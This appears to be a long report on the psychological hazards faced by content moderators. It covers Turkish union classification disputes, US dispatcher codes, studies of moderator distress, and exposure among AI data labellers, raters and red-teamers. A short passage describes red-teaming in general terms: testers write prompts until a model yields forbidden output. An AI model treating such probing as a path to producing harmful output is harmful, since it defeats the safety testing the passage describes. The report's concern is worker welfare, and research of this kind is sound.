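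The ministry originally listed call centres "operating in the communications sector" under communications, and the industry code for call centres in general, 82.20, under trade and office work. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, annulled the communications entry in March 2019, according to a note to Çalışma ve Sosyal Güvenlik Bakanlığı's *İşkolları Yönetmeliği*, the regulation that contains the list. On 1 September 2021 the ministry moved all of code 82.20 into communications through Çalışma ve Sosyal Güvenlik Bakanlığı's *İşkolları Yönetmeliğinde Değişiklik Yapılmasına Dair Yönetmelik* (2021).

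The next step is less well documented. In Labor Notes' *TikTok Moderators Fight against Trauma and for a Union*, Kıvanç Eliaçık, an official of a Turkish union confederation, writes that workers accuse Telus of exploiting a loophole. The company argued that call-centre staff were "general office" workers, and the top administrative court upheld the reclassification. He adds that office workers are not allowed union representation. That can't be right, because trade and office work is one of the sectors in which Turkish unions organise, and Sosyal-İş, which the article names as active in the campaign, is an office-sector union.

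The main obstacles to bargaining are eligibility and membership numbers. A union from the communications sector cannot bargain for an office workplace. If its members started again in the office sector, they would have to meet a threshold that the Court of Cassation (Yargıtay) quotes in *İşkolu Tespit Davasının Bekletici Mesele Yapılamayacağı* (2026). A union's members must include at least one per cent of all workers in its sector and more than half of those at the workplace, or 40 per cent if the agreement covers a business with several workplaces. The trade and office sector is the country's largest, with more than four million workers in recent official statistics. One per cent is therefore over 40,000 members, far more than Çağrı-İş would have even if it recruited every TikTok moderator at Telus.

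Turkish law has rules meant to stop employers from using sector disputes to block bargaining. Once a union has applied for recognition, a new decision about a workplace's sector takes effect only for the next bargaining period, and a pending sector dispute is not grounds for suspending the application. But if an employer objects to the recognition in court, another clause suspends it until the case is over.

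The court's 2026 ruling, which concerned a different company, shows how long that can take. A transport union applied in October 2016 with 28 members among 42 workers. The employer said that its other units counted too, which would have made 61 workers and left the union short of half. In February 2026, nine years and four months after the application, the court ruled for the union because the other units belonged to the metal sector and the union had been entitled to rely on the ministry's records.

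That reasoning may help Çağrı-İş, but it doesn't decide the Telus case. The 2026 ruling was about which units of one company to count, whereas Telus relies on a change to the classification of call centres generally. The date of that change could be decisive, because the court judges a union's application by the law in force on the day the union applied. Neither TBIJ nor Labor Notes gives the date of the change. The union was still fighting in court for recognition when TBIJ reported in March 2025.

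The union has lost some of its supporters. Fifteen dismissed workers have sued Telus, which says it let them go because of misconduct, poor performance or staff cuts. UNI Europa's *New firings at Telus in Türkiye renew calls to stop union busting* reports that about 30 more workers were dismissed, some of them union supporters. According to the union's leader, the workers' main complaints were low pay and pressure at work. They now have no recognised body to negotiate over either. An industry code has therefore affected the moderators' chances of better protection, even though their job title was accurate.

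Under Türkiye's 2012 safety law, the labour ministry also uses the industry code of a workplace's main activity to assign it to one of three hazard classes. Call centres are in the lowest class, where employers must renew the risk assessment at least every six years and offer medical examinations at least every five. In the highest class, they must renew the assessment at least every two years and offer examinations at least every year. The class also affects how much time a workplace doctor must spend on each employee.

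The hazard classification is separate from the list of union sectors, although both use the same codes. Moving call centres from office work to communications changed which unions could organise there but did not change their hazard class. A moderation site registered as a call centre would be in the low hazard class because of its code, whatever its workers' job titles. The employer would still have to assess the videos as a hazard, but could legally wait longer before repeating the assessment.

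### Emergency dispatchers in the United States

Like moderators, American 911 dispatchers do distressing work that looks clerical in official records. They listen to people being attacked or dying. The federal occupation system classifies them as public safety telecommunicators (code 43-5031), within the office and administrative support group. Police officers and firefighters are in the protective service group.

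Dispatchers' organisations, led by APCO International, want to move dispatchers from the clerical group to the protective service group. They asked for the change before the 2018 edition of the federal occupational codes, but the committee in charge refused. It said that it classifies occupations by the work people perform, and that this work was dispatching. It also believed that most dispatchers were not allowed to talk callers through medical procedures. Campaigners reply that dispatchers routinely coach callers through resuscitation and childbirth. Since 2019, members of Congress have repeatedly introduced a bill, the 911 SAVES Act, that would order the change. Dispatchers remain in the clerical group, and the next revision of the codes is due in 2028.

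The refusal suggests that classifying people by their actual work may not solve the problem. The committee considered what dispatchers do but paid little attention to what they hear. A coder could similarly overlook what moderators see and conclude, accurately, that they sort items into categories at a desk.

The clerical code has mattered less for dispatchers' compensation than the campaign to change it might suggest. Federal officials designed the codes for statistics, and states write their own rules on work-related PTSD. Since 2019, Minnesota has presumed that PTSD in certain occupations came from the job, and its list includes public safety dispatchers as well as police officers, firefighters and paramedics. Washington generally bars claims that treat a stress-related mental condition as an occupational disease, but it made an exception for police and firefighters in 2018 and added dispatchers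 in 2020. California's presumption took effect in 2020 and covered only firefighters and peace officers.

Dispatchers had the same federal code in all three states, yet the results differed because each legislature chose its own list. A better code might help campaigners persuade a legislature, but Minnesota and Washington acted without one.

None of the three lists includes content moderators. A moderator in Minnesota can still try to prove that the work caused the illness, but without the presumption that a dispatcher gets. Changing "customer service representative" to "content moderator" in the personnel file would not change that. Moderators would have to get their occupation added to the statute, as dispatchers did, but dispatchers had national associations and a job that legislators understood.

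### Accurate titles and missing protection

In Europe, Directive 89/391 requires employers to assess risks in every aspect of the work, regardless of job title. An employer who overlooks violent videos because the contract says "customer service" has failed to assess the job. On employment status, the ILO's Recommendation 198, from 2006, similarly advises countries to decide whether someone is an employee mainly from the facts, whatever the contract calls the relationship. Spain's agreement applies the same idea to grades. A Barcelona court also looked at what a moderator had been watching when it linked his mental illness to his work.

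An accurate title does not guarantee protection either. Telus employed its workers in Türkiye as content moderators, and almost all of the 13 current and former moderators TBIJ interviewed there said the work had affected them. They had to use their breaks to see a psychologist, and two said they couldn't get an appointment at all. "I prefer smoking," one moderator said. A worker quoted by Labor Notes said the company marked people as underperforming if they used too many "well-being minutes".

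Telus disputes this account. It told TBIJ that it offers "unlimited wellness breaks", rotates workers to limit their exposure and has licensed psychologists oversee its programme. Both accounts could be partly true. If moderators must meet a quota and keep their accuracy at 94 per cent, they may be allowed unlimited breaks but unable to take them without missing those targets. Their four scheduled fifteen-minute breaks, excluding lunch, total an hour, which is about as much break time as Spain's agreement gives a telephone agent.

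A worker's employer may affect their protection more than their job title does. EU-OSHA reports that platforms' own staff tend to have better conditions than people who do similar work at call centres and specialist firms, and that platform freelancers have the worst. Some call centres do provide counsellors or training. A group of technology companies wrote a guidebook on helping employees who handle images of child abuse, but it does not seem to have reached their subcontractors. None of these differences depends on the worker's job title. TikTok says its agreements with outsourcing firms require well-being support. If that requirement covers everyone on the project, a "customer service representative" who reviews TikTok videos should get the same support as a "content moderator".

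The objection is therefore right about the law and much of the practice, but it doesn't show that titles are harmless. An employer who knows about the danger and does too little has a different problem from one whose safety officer has never heard of the danger. A duty to examine the actual work also helps only if someone carries it out, or if a worker, union or inspector complains.

When a rule names job titles, the title decides who is covered. Türkiye's labour ministry (Çalışma ve Sosyal Güvenlik Bakanlığı) concluded in 2026, in *112 Acil Çağrı Merkezlerinde Görevli Personelin Ek Ödemesi Hk*, that in 112 emergency call centres an extra payment under the public-sector agreement covers only people with the title of call-answering officer or call-answering staff. That benefit is money, not trauma care, but an employer or a union could write a counselling clause in the same way. If the clause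 promised sessions to "content moderators" by title, a moderator with a customer-service title could be left out, though there is no documented case of this. The American PTSD laws also use lists, but they list occupations rather than titles, so a claimant's actual duties may count for more than the exact wording of a contract.

A worker's job title can influence a risk assessment but does not decide it. The title can affect which group the worker is placed in, which template the assessor uses and which examinations the doctor orders. If the title leads to a mistake in any of these, a visit to the moderation floor or a frank conversation with a supervisor can correct it. The title probably matters most in large firms where a few moderators share a grade with many telephone agents, and least at sites where everyone moderates for one client.

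A worker's job title doesn't affect eligibility for screen breaks and eye tests, since everyone who works at a screen qualifies. The title also makes no difference when an employer already knows what the work involves and still makes people give up a break to see a psychologist.

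## Assessing the psychological hazard

An employer who looks past the job title still has to judge how dangerous the work is. Surveys have repeatedly found a lot of distress among moderators, some of whom describe symptoms like those of police officers who investigate child abuse. But none of the main studies tested people before they started the job, so it is hard to say how much of the distress comes from the job. Researchers also disagree about whether the images or the working conditions do more harm.

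### How distressed moderators are

Three surveys used the CORE-10, a screening test of ten questions about the past week, each scored from 0 to 4. A total of 11 or more suggests a clinical level of distress, 13 or more is associated with depression, and 25 or more counts as severe distress.

Researchers at Middlesex University recruited moderators for *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (2024) through professional networks and social media, and asked them to pass the survey on to colleagues. Of the 213 who started it, 188 completed the CORE-10. Fifty-three per cent had a clinical level of distress, 48 per cent reached the score associated with depression, and only 7 per cent were in the healthy range. People who are struggling may be more likely to fill in such a survey, and there is no response rate for judging how selective the sample was because nobody knows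 how many moderators saw the invitation.

*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) avoided this problem by surveying a single company, which moderates for the entertainment industry. About 160 of its roughly 200 moderators took part. Most were men, and most lived in Asia. They had been in the job for under two years on average, compared with more than four in the earlier survey. Their average score was 10.7, and 34 per cent scored 13 or more. The earlier volunteers may therefore have been worse off than most moderators, although a different employer and a younger workforce could also explain the gap. The company's own staff sent out the survey link, which may have made some people cautious even though the survey was anonymous.

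The second survey also asked how moderators coped with stress. Those who tackled problems directly were less distressed, and those who relied on denial, alcohol or drugs were more distressed. Avoidance is itself a symptom of trauma, so this doesn't show that poor coping caused the distress. The results for emotion-focused coping, such as seeking support, are unclear because the paper links it to less distress in one passage and more in another.

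*Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found much higher scores among African moderators. Members of the moderators' online groups helped distribute flyers for the survey, and 134 people completed it. Most had worked on TikTok or for Meta. The average score was 21.9, double that at Spence and DeMarco's company, and more than a third of respondents scored in the severe range.

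Abdelkadir and colleagues treat that company as a global benchmark, but a single firm is a weak basis for one. All the company's participants were working as moderators at the time, whereas 83 of the 134 Africans had left the job. Two-thirds of the African sample saw distressing material several times a day, but only 29 per cent of the company's moderators saw any daily. A fairer comparison would use the 44 Africans who were still moderating for TikTok, whose average of 17.2 is still 6.5 points higher than the company's. Something was clearly worse for them, but the comparison can't show whether it was the material, the employer or life outside work.

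The percentages in these studies are even harder to compare than the averages. Fifty-five per cent of the African moderators had "moderate to severe" or "severe" distress, which meant a score of about 20 or more. Spence and DeMarco put 24 per cent of their sample in a "moderate-to-severe" group, but they used only three groups, so this one must have included people with lower scores. The averages used for comparison with the general population also differ. Spence and DeMarco cite 4.7, from a sample of 535 adults, while Abdelkadir and colleagues cite 9.9. The company's moderators had an average score more than twice the first figure but close to the second.

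Former moderators may be worse off than current ones. The 34 who had left TikTok averaged 21.1, nearly four points more than those still working on it. Abdelkadir and colleagues interpret this as lasting damage from the job, but the most distressed people could also be the ones who quit. Losing the job may also have made people worse, since former moderators without other work scored about four points higher than those who had found some. If the most distressed people do quit, a survey of current staff will make a harmful workplace look safer than it is.

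In UNI Global Union's survey of 206 moderators, about 81 per cent said their employer should do more to support their mental health, and more than 70 per cent moderated sexually explicit or violent content. The union did not report clinical scores. Complaints about mental health were half as common among moderators who felt adequately trained. Good training may help, but firms that train people properly probably also treat them better in other ways, and moderators who are coping may rate their training more favourably. A union's survey is also likely to attract workers with grievances.

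### Intrusive images and avoidance

A CORE-10 score doesn't show whether a moderator is distressed because they keep remembering a video or because they can't pay the rent. Someone has to ask them what is on their mind to find out.

Spence, Bifulco and colleagues (2023), in *The Psychological Impacts of Content Moderation on Content Moderators*, interviewed 11 people in eight countries who had moderated child sexual abuse material. They recruited the moderators through social media, existing contacts and referrals. Images of abuse came back to some moderators when they were near children or having sex with their partners. A couple had begun to avoid children. Others had nightmares or could not get to sleep, and some had become suspicious of people in general. One coped by treating the material as if it were a television series.

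Some of the 11 first said that the job had not affected them, but when asked further questions, all of them described a current or past problem. A manager who only asks "Are you coping?" will therefore miss a good deal. However, persistent questions would probably uncover some difficulty in almost any job, and the interviewers did not use a diagnostic test, so their study shows what kinds of symptoms to ask about but not how many moderators have PTSD.

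*Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which doctors in Barcelona made a diagnosis. The patient, a 35-year-old woman with no relevant psychiatric history, had moderated content for five years, including sexual assault and paedophilia. For a year she had suffered daily panic attacks, intrusive images, insomnia and nightmares. She feared intensely for her son's safety and avoided being with him. Therapy and the antidepressant sertraline helped only partly, and most of her symptoms persisted.

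One case can't show how common this is, and doctors tend to publish striking ones. But the patient's symptoms match what she had watched, and a sales target seems unlikely to have caused them. Her case also shows why sick leave is a poor measure of the hazard, since someone may work for years before becoming ill and then stay ill after leaving.

### Moderators and customer-service staff

The best way to assess the psychological hazard hidden by a customer-service job title would be to test moderators and telephone agents at the same outsourcing firm. The closest to this is the American part of the study by Gauthier and colleagues, which compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 people who labelled data or provided technical customer support and did not expect to see distressing material. The two groups were similar in age, education and income. More than half of each group earned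 at least $90,000 a year, so their circumstances were very different from those of a moderator in Nairobi.

Everyone completed questionnaires and had an interview with a trained clinical assessor. The table gives the number of people with each result.

| | Moderators (19) | Data labellers and support staff (26) |
|---|---|---|
| Above the PTSD questionnaire's cut-off | 5 | 4 |
| Current PTSD, by interview | 1 | 0 |
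| Above the depression questionnaire's cut-off | 8 | 8 |
| Current mood disorder, by interview | 3 | 0 |
| Past major depression, by interview | 11 | 7 |
| Moderate or worse physical symptoms, such as headaches | 17 | 13 |
| Hazardous drinking | 2 | 10 |

The groups did not differ significantly on the questionnaires for PTSD or depression. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that customer-support workers are already under strain from frustrating clients and strict schedules. An employer who gave moderators and telephone agents the same general questionnaire could easily conclude that the two jobs carried similar risks.

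The interviews did find a difference, which Gauthier and colleagues emphasize. They report that moderators were eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, but that figure is based on three moderators and nobody in the comparison group, and the difference had disappeared three months later. They also report much more severe PTSD symptoms among moderators. Some of that gap arises because the interviewers rated symptoms only in people who had experienced something that could count as a trauma. All 19 moderators had, but only one person in the comparison group had, so the other 25 were counted as zeros in the average.

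The rule does identify what a general questionnaire misses. Every moderator had seen material at work that could cause PTSD, compared with almost nobody in the other group. Both groups had similar numbers of intrusive memories about work, but the moderators found their worst ones about twice as distressing. An assessor should therefore ask what people remember and how much it distresses them.

This comparison is weak evidence for any claim about job titles. The second group mixed data labellers with customer-support staff, and the study did not report their results separately. The study also grouped participants by their actual work, so it could not show what happens when a moderator has a customer-service title. Abdelkadir and colleagues heard from people who had answered advertisements mentioning "customer service", but they did not compare scores by title either.

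One result suggests that moving from customer service to moderation can be good for people. At Spence and DeMarco's company, 89 of the 160 moderators had previously worked in customer support, mostly answering players' questions about games and accounts. Half of them said their wellbeing had improved since the move. The company's wellbeing service, designed specifically for moderators, may have helped, and some people had probably escaped rude customers. Also, 71 of the 160 moderators saw distressing material less than once a month or never, so the new job may simply have been more pleasant for many of them. The result excludes anyone who moved, hated the job and left.

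### What the scores can't establish

A high score on a questionnaire is a reason to see a clinician, who may or may not find an illness. In Gauthier and colleagues' American sample, the PTSD questionnaire flagged five of the 19 moderators, and interviewers diagnosed one. The same team surveyed another 166 moderators by emailing contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. Twenty-six per cent scored above the PTSD cut-off and 48 per cent above the depression cut-off. Nobody interviewed these moderators, so the survey doesn't establish that a quarter of them had PTSD. If the questionnaire overstated the problem as much as it seemed to in the American sample, the true share would be about 5 per cent, but a single diagnosis is too little to base a correction on.

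Even a correct diagnosis doesn't show when the illness began. Eleven of the 19 American moderators had suffered major depression at some point, perhaps before they took the job. The PTSD questionnaire also covers trauma from any part of a person's life. A firm could deal with both problems by testing recruits before their first shift and again later. It would have to keep the first result from whoever makes hiring decisions, or applicants would have good reason to lie.

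Researchers don't yet have a scale designed and thoroughly tested for this work. In *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review*, Gonzalez and Matias (2024) reviewed 143 studies that tested scales in related occupations and picked out 12 scales that might suit content reviewers. Most were for therapists, nurses or social workers, who meet the people they are trying to help. One of the 12, the Vicarious Trauma Scale, includes a question about whether workers feel helpless to assist their clients, which makes little sense to someone who removes a video and never learns what happened to the person in it. The scale also includes a question about how much distressing material a person's job involves and adds the answer to their trauma score, so the score would rise with reported exposure even if the exposure caused no trauma.

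Language is another difficulty. Gonzalez and Matias found that researchers had validated the leading scale for secondary traumatic stress in three languages and five countries, and had tested two scales of how trauma changes people's beliefs only in English. Their review covered only papers published in English, so it may have missed some tests, but it gives good reason to doubt that a score in Manila means the same as one in Nairobi. They strongly advise against comparing countries with scales that nobody has validated for that purpose.

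This advice weakens the comparison between African moderators and the rest. Abdelkadir and colleagues note that researchers have found a longer version of the CORE-10 acceptable in Kenya and have tested the wellbeing scale in Tanzania and South Africa. These findings support using the scales in those three countries, but the study's sample covered 12. They also don't show that people in Africa and Asia with the same level of distress would give the same answers. Wording alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 11 points, but the exact size of the gap means little.

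These weaknesses can bias estimates in either direction. Samples of volunteers may overstate the problem, while surveys of current staff miss people who became ill and left. Moderators may also hide symptoms from an employer. Where clinicians are scarce, many illnesses will go undiagnosed. Kenya, for example, has about 0.2 mental health professionals for every 100,000 people. The reported diagnoses of former Facebook moderators there concern people who are suing, so they don't show how common illness is among moderators generally. The evidence justifies treating moderation as a hazard, but it isn't good enough for an employer to reliably predict the rate of illness.

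### Images or working conditions?

In both Middlesex surveys, moderators who saw distressing material every day were more distressed than those who saw it less than monthly. At Spence and DeMarco's company, the difference was 4.7 points on the CORE-10. The researchers call this a dose-response effect, which normally means that harm rises steadily with exposure, but people who saw such material weekly or monthly scored almost the same as those who rarely or never did. Daily exposure may leave people no time to recover, or harm may start only above a certain level of exposure. Moderators also judged for themselves what was distressing, so someone who was already unwell might have counted more material.

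Abdelkadir and colleagues found a similar link. They measured exposure on a scale with seven levels, from rarely to several times a day. Each step up was associated with a rise of 0.9 points, or more than five points from the lowest level to the highest. The content of people's symptoms also suggests that the images matter, because a bad manager can cause insomnia and depression but is unlikely to make someone think of child abuse during sex.

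The argument for working conditions starts with a result from *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*. The link between exposure and distress was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for whether moderators talked to colleagues about upsetting material, heard how their work helped users, and felt bad about taking breaks. They concluded that the work environment was vital to protecting moderators. That may be right, but depressed people often withdraw from colleagues and feel guilty about resting, and the researchers acknowledge that feeling bad about breaks could be a symptom. If it is, adjusting for it removed part of the harm the analysis was meant to explain.

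Gauthier and colleagues make the fullest argument that how work is organised often matters more than the amount of exposure. The 166 moderators in their international sample spent an average of three hours a day on distressing material, and the number of hours did not predict PTSD or depression. Those who thought their workplace took wellbeing seriously were less depressed, and so were those who had told more people about their job. The researchers suggest that when everyone sees roughly the same amount, perhaps because employers cap it, other differences determine who becomes ill. They don't claim that exposure is harmless, and they expect that it might matter more where it varies more.

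That theory is sensible, but the results support it less well than the paper suggests. The analysis of hours also adjusted for distress from intrusive memories of the material. If longer exposure makes people ill by giving them more distressing memories, this adjustment hides much of the effect of the hours. The estimate for hours is also very uncertain. Among people with a qualifying trauma, each extra hour a day was associated with a score 0.6 points higher on the PTSD questionnaire, but the plausible range ran from a slight decrease to an increase of 1.9 points. At the top of that range, someone with six hours of distressing material a day would score nearly eight points more than someone with two hours, which would matter on a questionnaire with a cut-off of 27.5.

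The measure of workplace culture is also limited, because people who are depressed may judge their employer more harshly. It consisted of 13 statements, such as whether wellness was part of the company's culture. A poorer culture was associated with worse depression in both of the study's samples, but it did not predict PTSD in either. The strongest predictor of both conditions was how often people had negative thoughts about themselves and their future. Such thoughts are close to being symptoms of depression, and they describe a person's state of mind, not how a firm is run. Microsoft, which uses moderators, paid for the research but had no role in the design or analysis, according to the paper.

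The African interviews give a better idea of what bad organisation involves. One TikTok moderator's work permit had expired, and he panicked whenever he saw a police officer on his way to the shops. Another had to keep refreshing an empty queue after he finished the reported videos, because the software tracked how much of the hour he was active. Others could not afford a counsellor outside the company. Fear of the police and lack of money would be stressful whatever the videos showed. But Abdelkadir and colleagues did not include pay, permits or targets in their statistical analysis, so they can't say how these compare with exposure.

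Much of this dispute comes from treating the two causes as competing explanations. A moderator with a target of one video every few seconds sees more violence and has less time to recover from it. A manager who lets people swap queues after a bad morning reduces their exposure. Spence and colleagues interviewed moderators of child abuse material, who described the quotas as a strain on top of the content, made worse by managers who seemed not to understand what the moderators were watching.

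How much a misleading job title matters depends on whether the harm comes mainly from the images or from working conditions. A risk assessment for telephone agents would normally cover targets, monitoring, breaks and difficult managers. If these caused nearly all the harm, a moderator with a customer-service title would lose relatively little from being assessed as a telephone agent, but the mistake becomes more dangerous the more harm the images cause. There is already enough evidence of harm from the images that every employer should include them in the assessment. There is also enough evidence about working conditions to conclude that removing the worst videos would not make a badly run site safe.

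To separate the causes, researchers would need to change one while holding the other steady. A firm could cut the amount of distressing material on some teams without changing their targets or pay, and lower the targets on other teams without changing the material. If it chose the teams at random, any later difference in symptoms would be fairly convincing evidence about the causes. Exposing people to extra violent material for an experiment would be unethical, but a firm that planned to introduce both improvements could start with different ones on different teams. Researchers would also have to measure exposure from software records, test people before they began the job and keep in touch with those who left. Gauthier and colleagues call for several studies along these lines, including research that follows workers from their first days to their last. Trials of support programmes are useful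 for other reasons, but researchers can't tell what made people ill from whether counselling helps them.

### Why the assessment should go by queue

An employer should assess both the images and the working conditions as psychosocial risks without waiting for those studies. The immediate difficulty is finding out who faces these risks, and a site average can be badly misleading.

Suppose a site's 100 moderators each review 400 items a day, and 5 per cent of the items are distressing. That makes 2,000 distressing items a day. If the site shares them equally, each moderator sees 20. If it sends them all to a queue that ten people work on, those ten see 200 each and the other ninety see none, although the average across all 100 moderators is still 20.

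| | Shared equally | Sent to ten people |
|---|---|---|
| Distressing items per day | 20 for everyone | 200 for ten people, none for ninety |
| Share of each person's work | 5% | 50% for ten people, 0% for ninety |
| Time per day, at 50 seconds an item | About 17 minutes | About 2 hours 47 minutes for ten people |
| Items in a year of 220 working days | 4,400 | 44,000 for ten people |

An assessor who used the average would plan for 17 minutes of distressing material a day. The ten people in the specialist queue would get nearly three hours, about as much as Gauthier and colleagues' international sample. A survey of the whole site might not reveal the mistake. If the ten scored 4.7 points higher on the CORE-10, which was the difference between staff with daily and rare exposure at Spence and DeMarco's company, the site's average score would rise by less than half a point.

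Exposure can be just as uneven at real sites. A moderator told UNI Global Union that a team leader gave all the sexually explicit material to one worker because that person seemed to be the best at it. In Portugal, a moderator on the evening shift said some people handled three or four times as much content as others, because more arrived in the evening and fewer people were there to review it. When the moderator complained, managers said this was why they put the good workers on that shift. Of the moderators at Spence and DeMarco's company, 46 saw distressing material daily and 71 hardly ever did. A safety officer could not have used job titles, even accurate ones, to tell which of them to worry about.

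Sending the worst material to a few people isn't always wrong, because it spares everyone else. A moderator whom Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed recommended separate queues for dangerous content, as long as the people who worked on them got much longer breaks. But the employer has to know that it has created a small group at high risk.

The assessor should therefore examine each queue separately, recording what kinds of distressing material arrive, how often, how fast people must work, and whether they can skip an item or switch to something else without losing pay. The assessor should then add up each person's hours across all their queues, including those of customer service staff who moderate for only part of the day. The assessor can use the same method to check whether one shift or one especially accurate worker is getting far more than a fair share of the distressing material.

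People on the same queue can still react differently. One moderator whom Spence and colleagues interviewed found bestiality unbearable because she had a dog, and others found text more upsetting than pictures. The assessor should ask people on every queue about intrusive memories, sleep and avoidance, as well as workload and managers. With only ten people on a queue, a manager could easily guess who gave which answers, so someone outside management should collect them and report only what the employer needs to act on. Privacy also affects the quality of the answers. At the company Spence and DeMarco studied, 31 per cent of moderators had at least some concerns about the confidentiality of the wellbeing service, and they were more distressed than the rest.

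The assessor also has to recheck the queues when their contents change. Gonzalez and Matias note that a war, a natural disaster or a new policy can quickly create a need for more reviewers, including people who have never done the work. An assessment from a quiet month would be a poor guide to what these reviewers will see.

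## Recognising the same risk in AI training and testing

An employer who looks for harmful exposure only among content moderators can overlook other workers who see the same kind of material. AI developers pay people to label abusive text and images, to score chatbots' answers, and to provoke models into producing things they are meant to refuse, which is known as adversarial testing. These workers may not have "moderator" in their job titles, but their work often overlaps with moderation. In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who worked with online content and found that 25 did at least two of moderation, labelling and adversarial testing.

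### Labelling material for a safety filter

Workers who label text for a safety filter mark each passage as, for example, hate speech, a threat or sexual abuse. They read much the same material as moderators, but a larger share of it may be distressing. Moderators review posts that people have reported, often for trivial reasons, whereas a developer who wants a filter to catch child abuse needs many examples of it and may select passages accordingly. The share of distressing passages will vary by project.

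Some of the usual protections also don't work for text. A worker can blur an image or mute a video and still get some idea of what it shows, but can't label a paragraph without being able to read it. Zhang and colleagues note that research on protective tools has dealt mostly with images and video, yet 32 of the 36 data labellers in their survey worked with text. Skimming is harder when the labels depend on fine distinctions. Someone deciding whether a character in a sexual story is a child must read the story properly, and will probably picture it. Labelling also protects nobody until the filter is in use, whereas a moderator can at least take a video down.

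The best-known case comes from Kenya, where workers labelled abusive text for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, through Sama. According to press reports, Kenyans working on ChatGPT earned less than $2 an hour. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes content moderators for ChatGPT, Meta and TikTok all demanding that technology companies face up to the harm their business does to people. ChatGPT has no feed of users' posts, so "content moderator" describes the material its workers were exposed to better than it describes their task.

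Kenyan labellers more generally complain about the support they get. 404 Media's *AI Is African Intelligence* reports that they look at horrific content for hours at a stretch with few mental health resources. Their organisation, the Data Labelers Association, is campaigning for better care and looser non-disclosure agreements. According to the news agency AFP, the association wants a code of conduct that guarantees an employment contract, breaks, and psychological support for anyone exposed to harmful content.

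According to AFP, OpenAI says it takes appropriate action for breach of contract when its stipulations are not met. But OpenAI cannot easily find out about a breach. The contract is between two companies, and the contractor has no reason to report itself. A labeller who has signed a strict non-disclosure agreement, and may not know the client's name, is unlikely to report a breach either.

### Rating a chatbot's answers

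A rater reads a user's question and scores one or more chatbot answers to it. La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA* (2026) describes a study of 35 Europeans who do this on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. Thousands of people in Europe score answers to real queries there at odd hours.

It matters that the queries come from real people. A rater who reads a user's message to a chatbot about suicide probably has no way to reply. Moderators feel a similar strain when they see a crime and can do nothing about it. A telephone agent, by contrast, can keep a caller talking or fetch a supervisor.

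Raters who score a chatbot's advice on building a bomb or ending one's life must also read it closely enough to judge how dangerous it is. Most questions will be about recipes, homework or computer code, so distressing ones may arrive without warning. An assessor who watches a rater for an hour could easily see none of them.

### Making a model misbehave

Developers call adversarial testing "red-teaming", after military exercises in which some soldiers play the enemy. The tester pretends to be a malicious user, thinks of a harm the model might help cause, and writes prompts until the model produces forbidden output. The tester then records the output and how harmful it could be, so that the developer can fix the fault, and starts again.

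Testing differs from moderation because the tester helps to create the material. One tester interviewed by Zhang and colleagues read white supremacist blogs to learn how people there talk. Another preferred to work from a prepared list of prompts, because it was reassuring to think "I didn't come up with this". The better people were at getting harmful output from a model, the worse they could feel about themselves. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) quotes two testers who expected to go on remembering "that dead face swinging from the hand fisted in its hair".

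Pendse and colleagues argue that taking part in something harmful can cause damage that watching it does not. They draw on the idea of moral injury, the guilt and shame that can follow when people do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. American veterans who had killed someone had more symptoms of PTSD than other veterans, even after researchers allowed for how much violence they had seen. The comparison with testers is limited, because the veterans had killed real people, while testers know they are typing to a machine.

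More relevant evidence comes from a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman. They showed physical signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real. The stress was weaker, but still present, when she communicated only by text, so a written exchange with a chatbot could plausibly upset someone. However, a racing heart during an experiment is much less serious than a lasting illness. The professional testers in Zhang and colleagues' survey also spent less time on such content, a median of 15 hours a week, while most of the people surveyed spent 30 to 40.

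### Barcelona and India

Some workers don't know that they are training AI. El Salto's *Moderadores de Facebook y TikTok* (2026) reports that moderators in Barcelona were assured that they were tracking fake news. They worked in great secrecy and spent years watching the worst content on social media, and the article's headline says that their mental health was sacrificed to train AI. Infosperber's *Facebook und Tiktok* (2026), published in German five days earlier, says that nobody told the moderators what the work was for. The two articles seem to tell the same story, so they count as one account.

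Only one of the two complaints in the account is directly about health. Anyone who expects to check false news and then watches killings has had no chance to prepare or refuse. Even an honest description of fake-news work can leave out a good deal, because a false story about a disaster can come with a real photograph of one. Intercept Brasil found Brazilians who earned a few cents a post for classifying sensitive false content about the floods in Rio Grande do Sul for Meta's AI training.

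The other complaint is that nobody told workers what their work was for. This is probably common, since automated moderation requires moderators' decisions, as AlgorithmWatch's *Moderators exploited to train AI* points out. A developer's later use of the label doesn't make a video more violent, but people may want a say in whether they help build a system that could replace them, and moderators who hear how their work helps users tend to be less distressed.

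If an employer values accurate labels, its best workers may see the worst material. *Lavorare per la macchina* (Espinosa, 2026), an illustrated pamphlet, tells of the life and death of a content moderator. Espinosa, a social psychologist who has worked as a moderator himself, writes that high performers were "rewarded" with increasingly violent streams, including suicides and abused children. This is one man's literary account, but moderators elsewhere have described team leaders who gave the worst queues to the most accurate people.

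In India, often nobody is clearly in charge. BehanBox's *India's AI boom runs on women's unpaid care and cognitive labour* (2026) describes educated women who take low-paid data work because it promises flexibility and can be done remotely. Clients push vendors to lower their prices, and vendors compete by cutting labour costs. Someone in Chittoor might work at an outsourcing centre for a Hyderabad start-up that labels data for a company in London. The London company knows what is in the data, the start-up writes the contract and the centre supervises the workers. A proper risk assessment would need information from all three.

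BehanBox also reports that generative AI has often increased workers' exposure to extreme and violent content since 2022. Lower prices make this more dangerous, because counselling and paid breaks are among the easiest costs for a vendor to leave out of a bid. It is unclear how many of the women see such material.

### What researchers have measured

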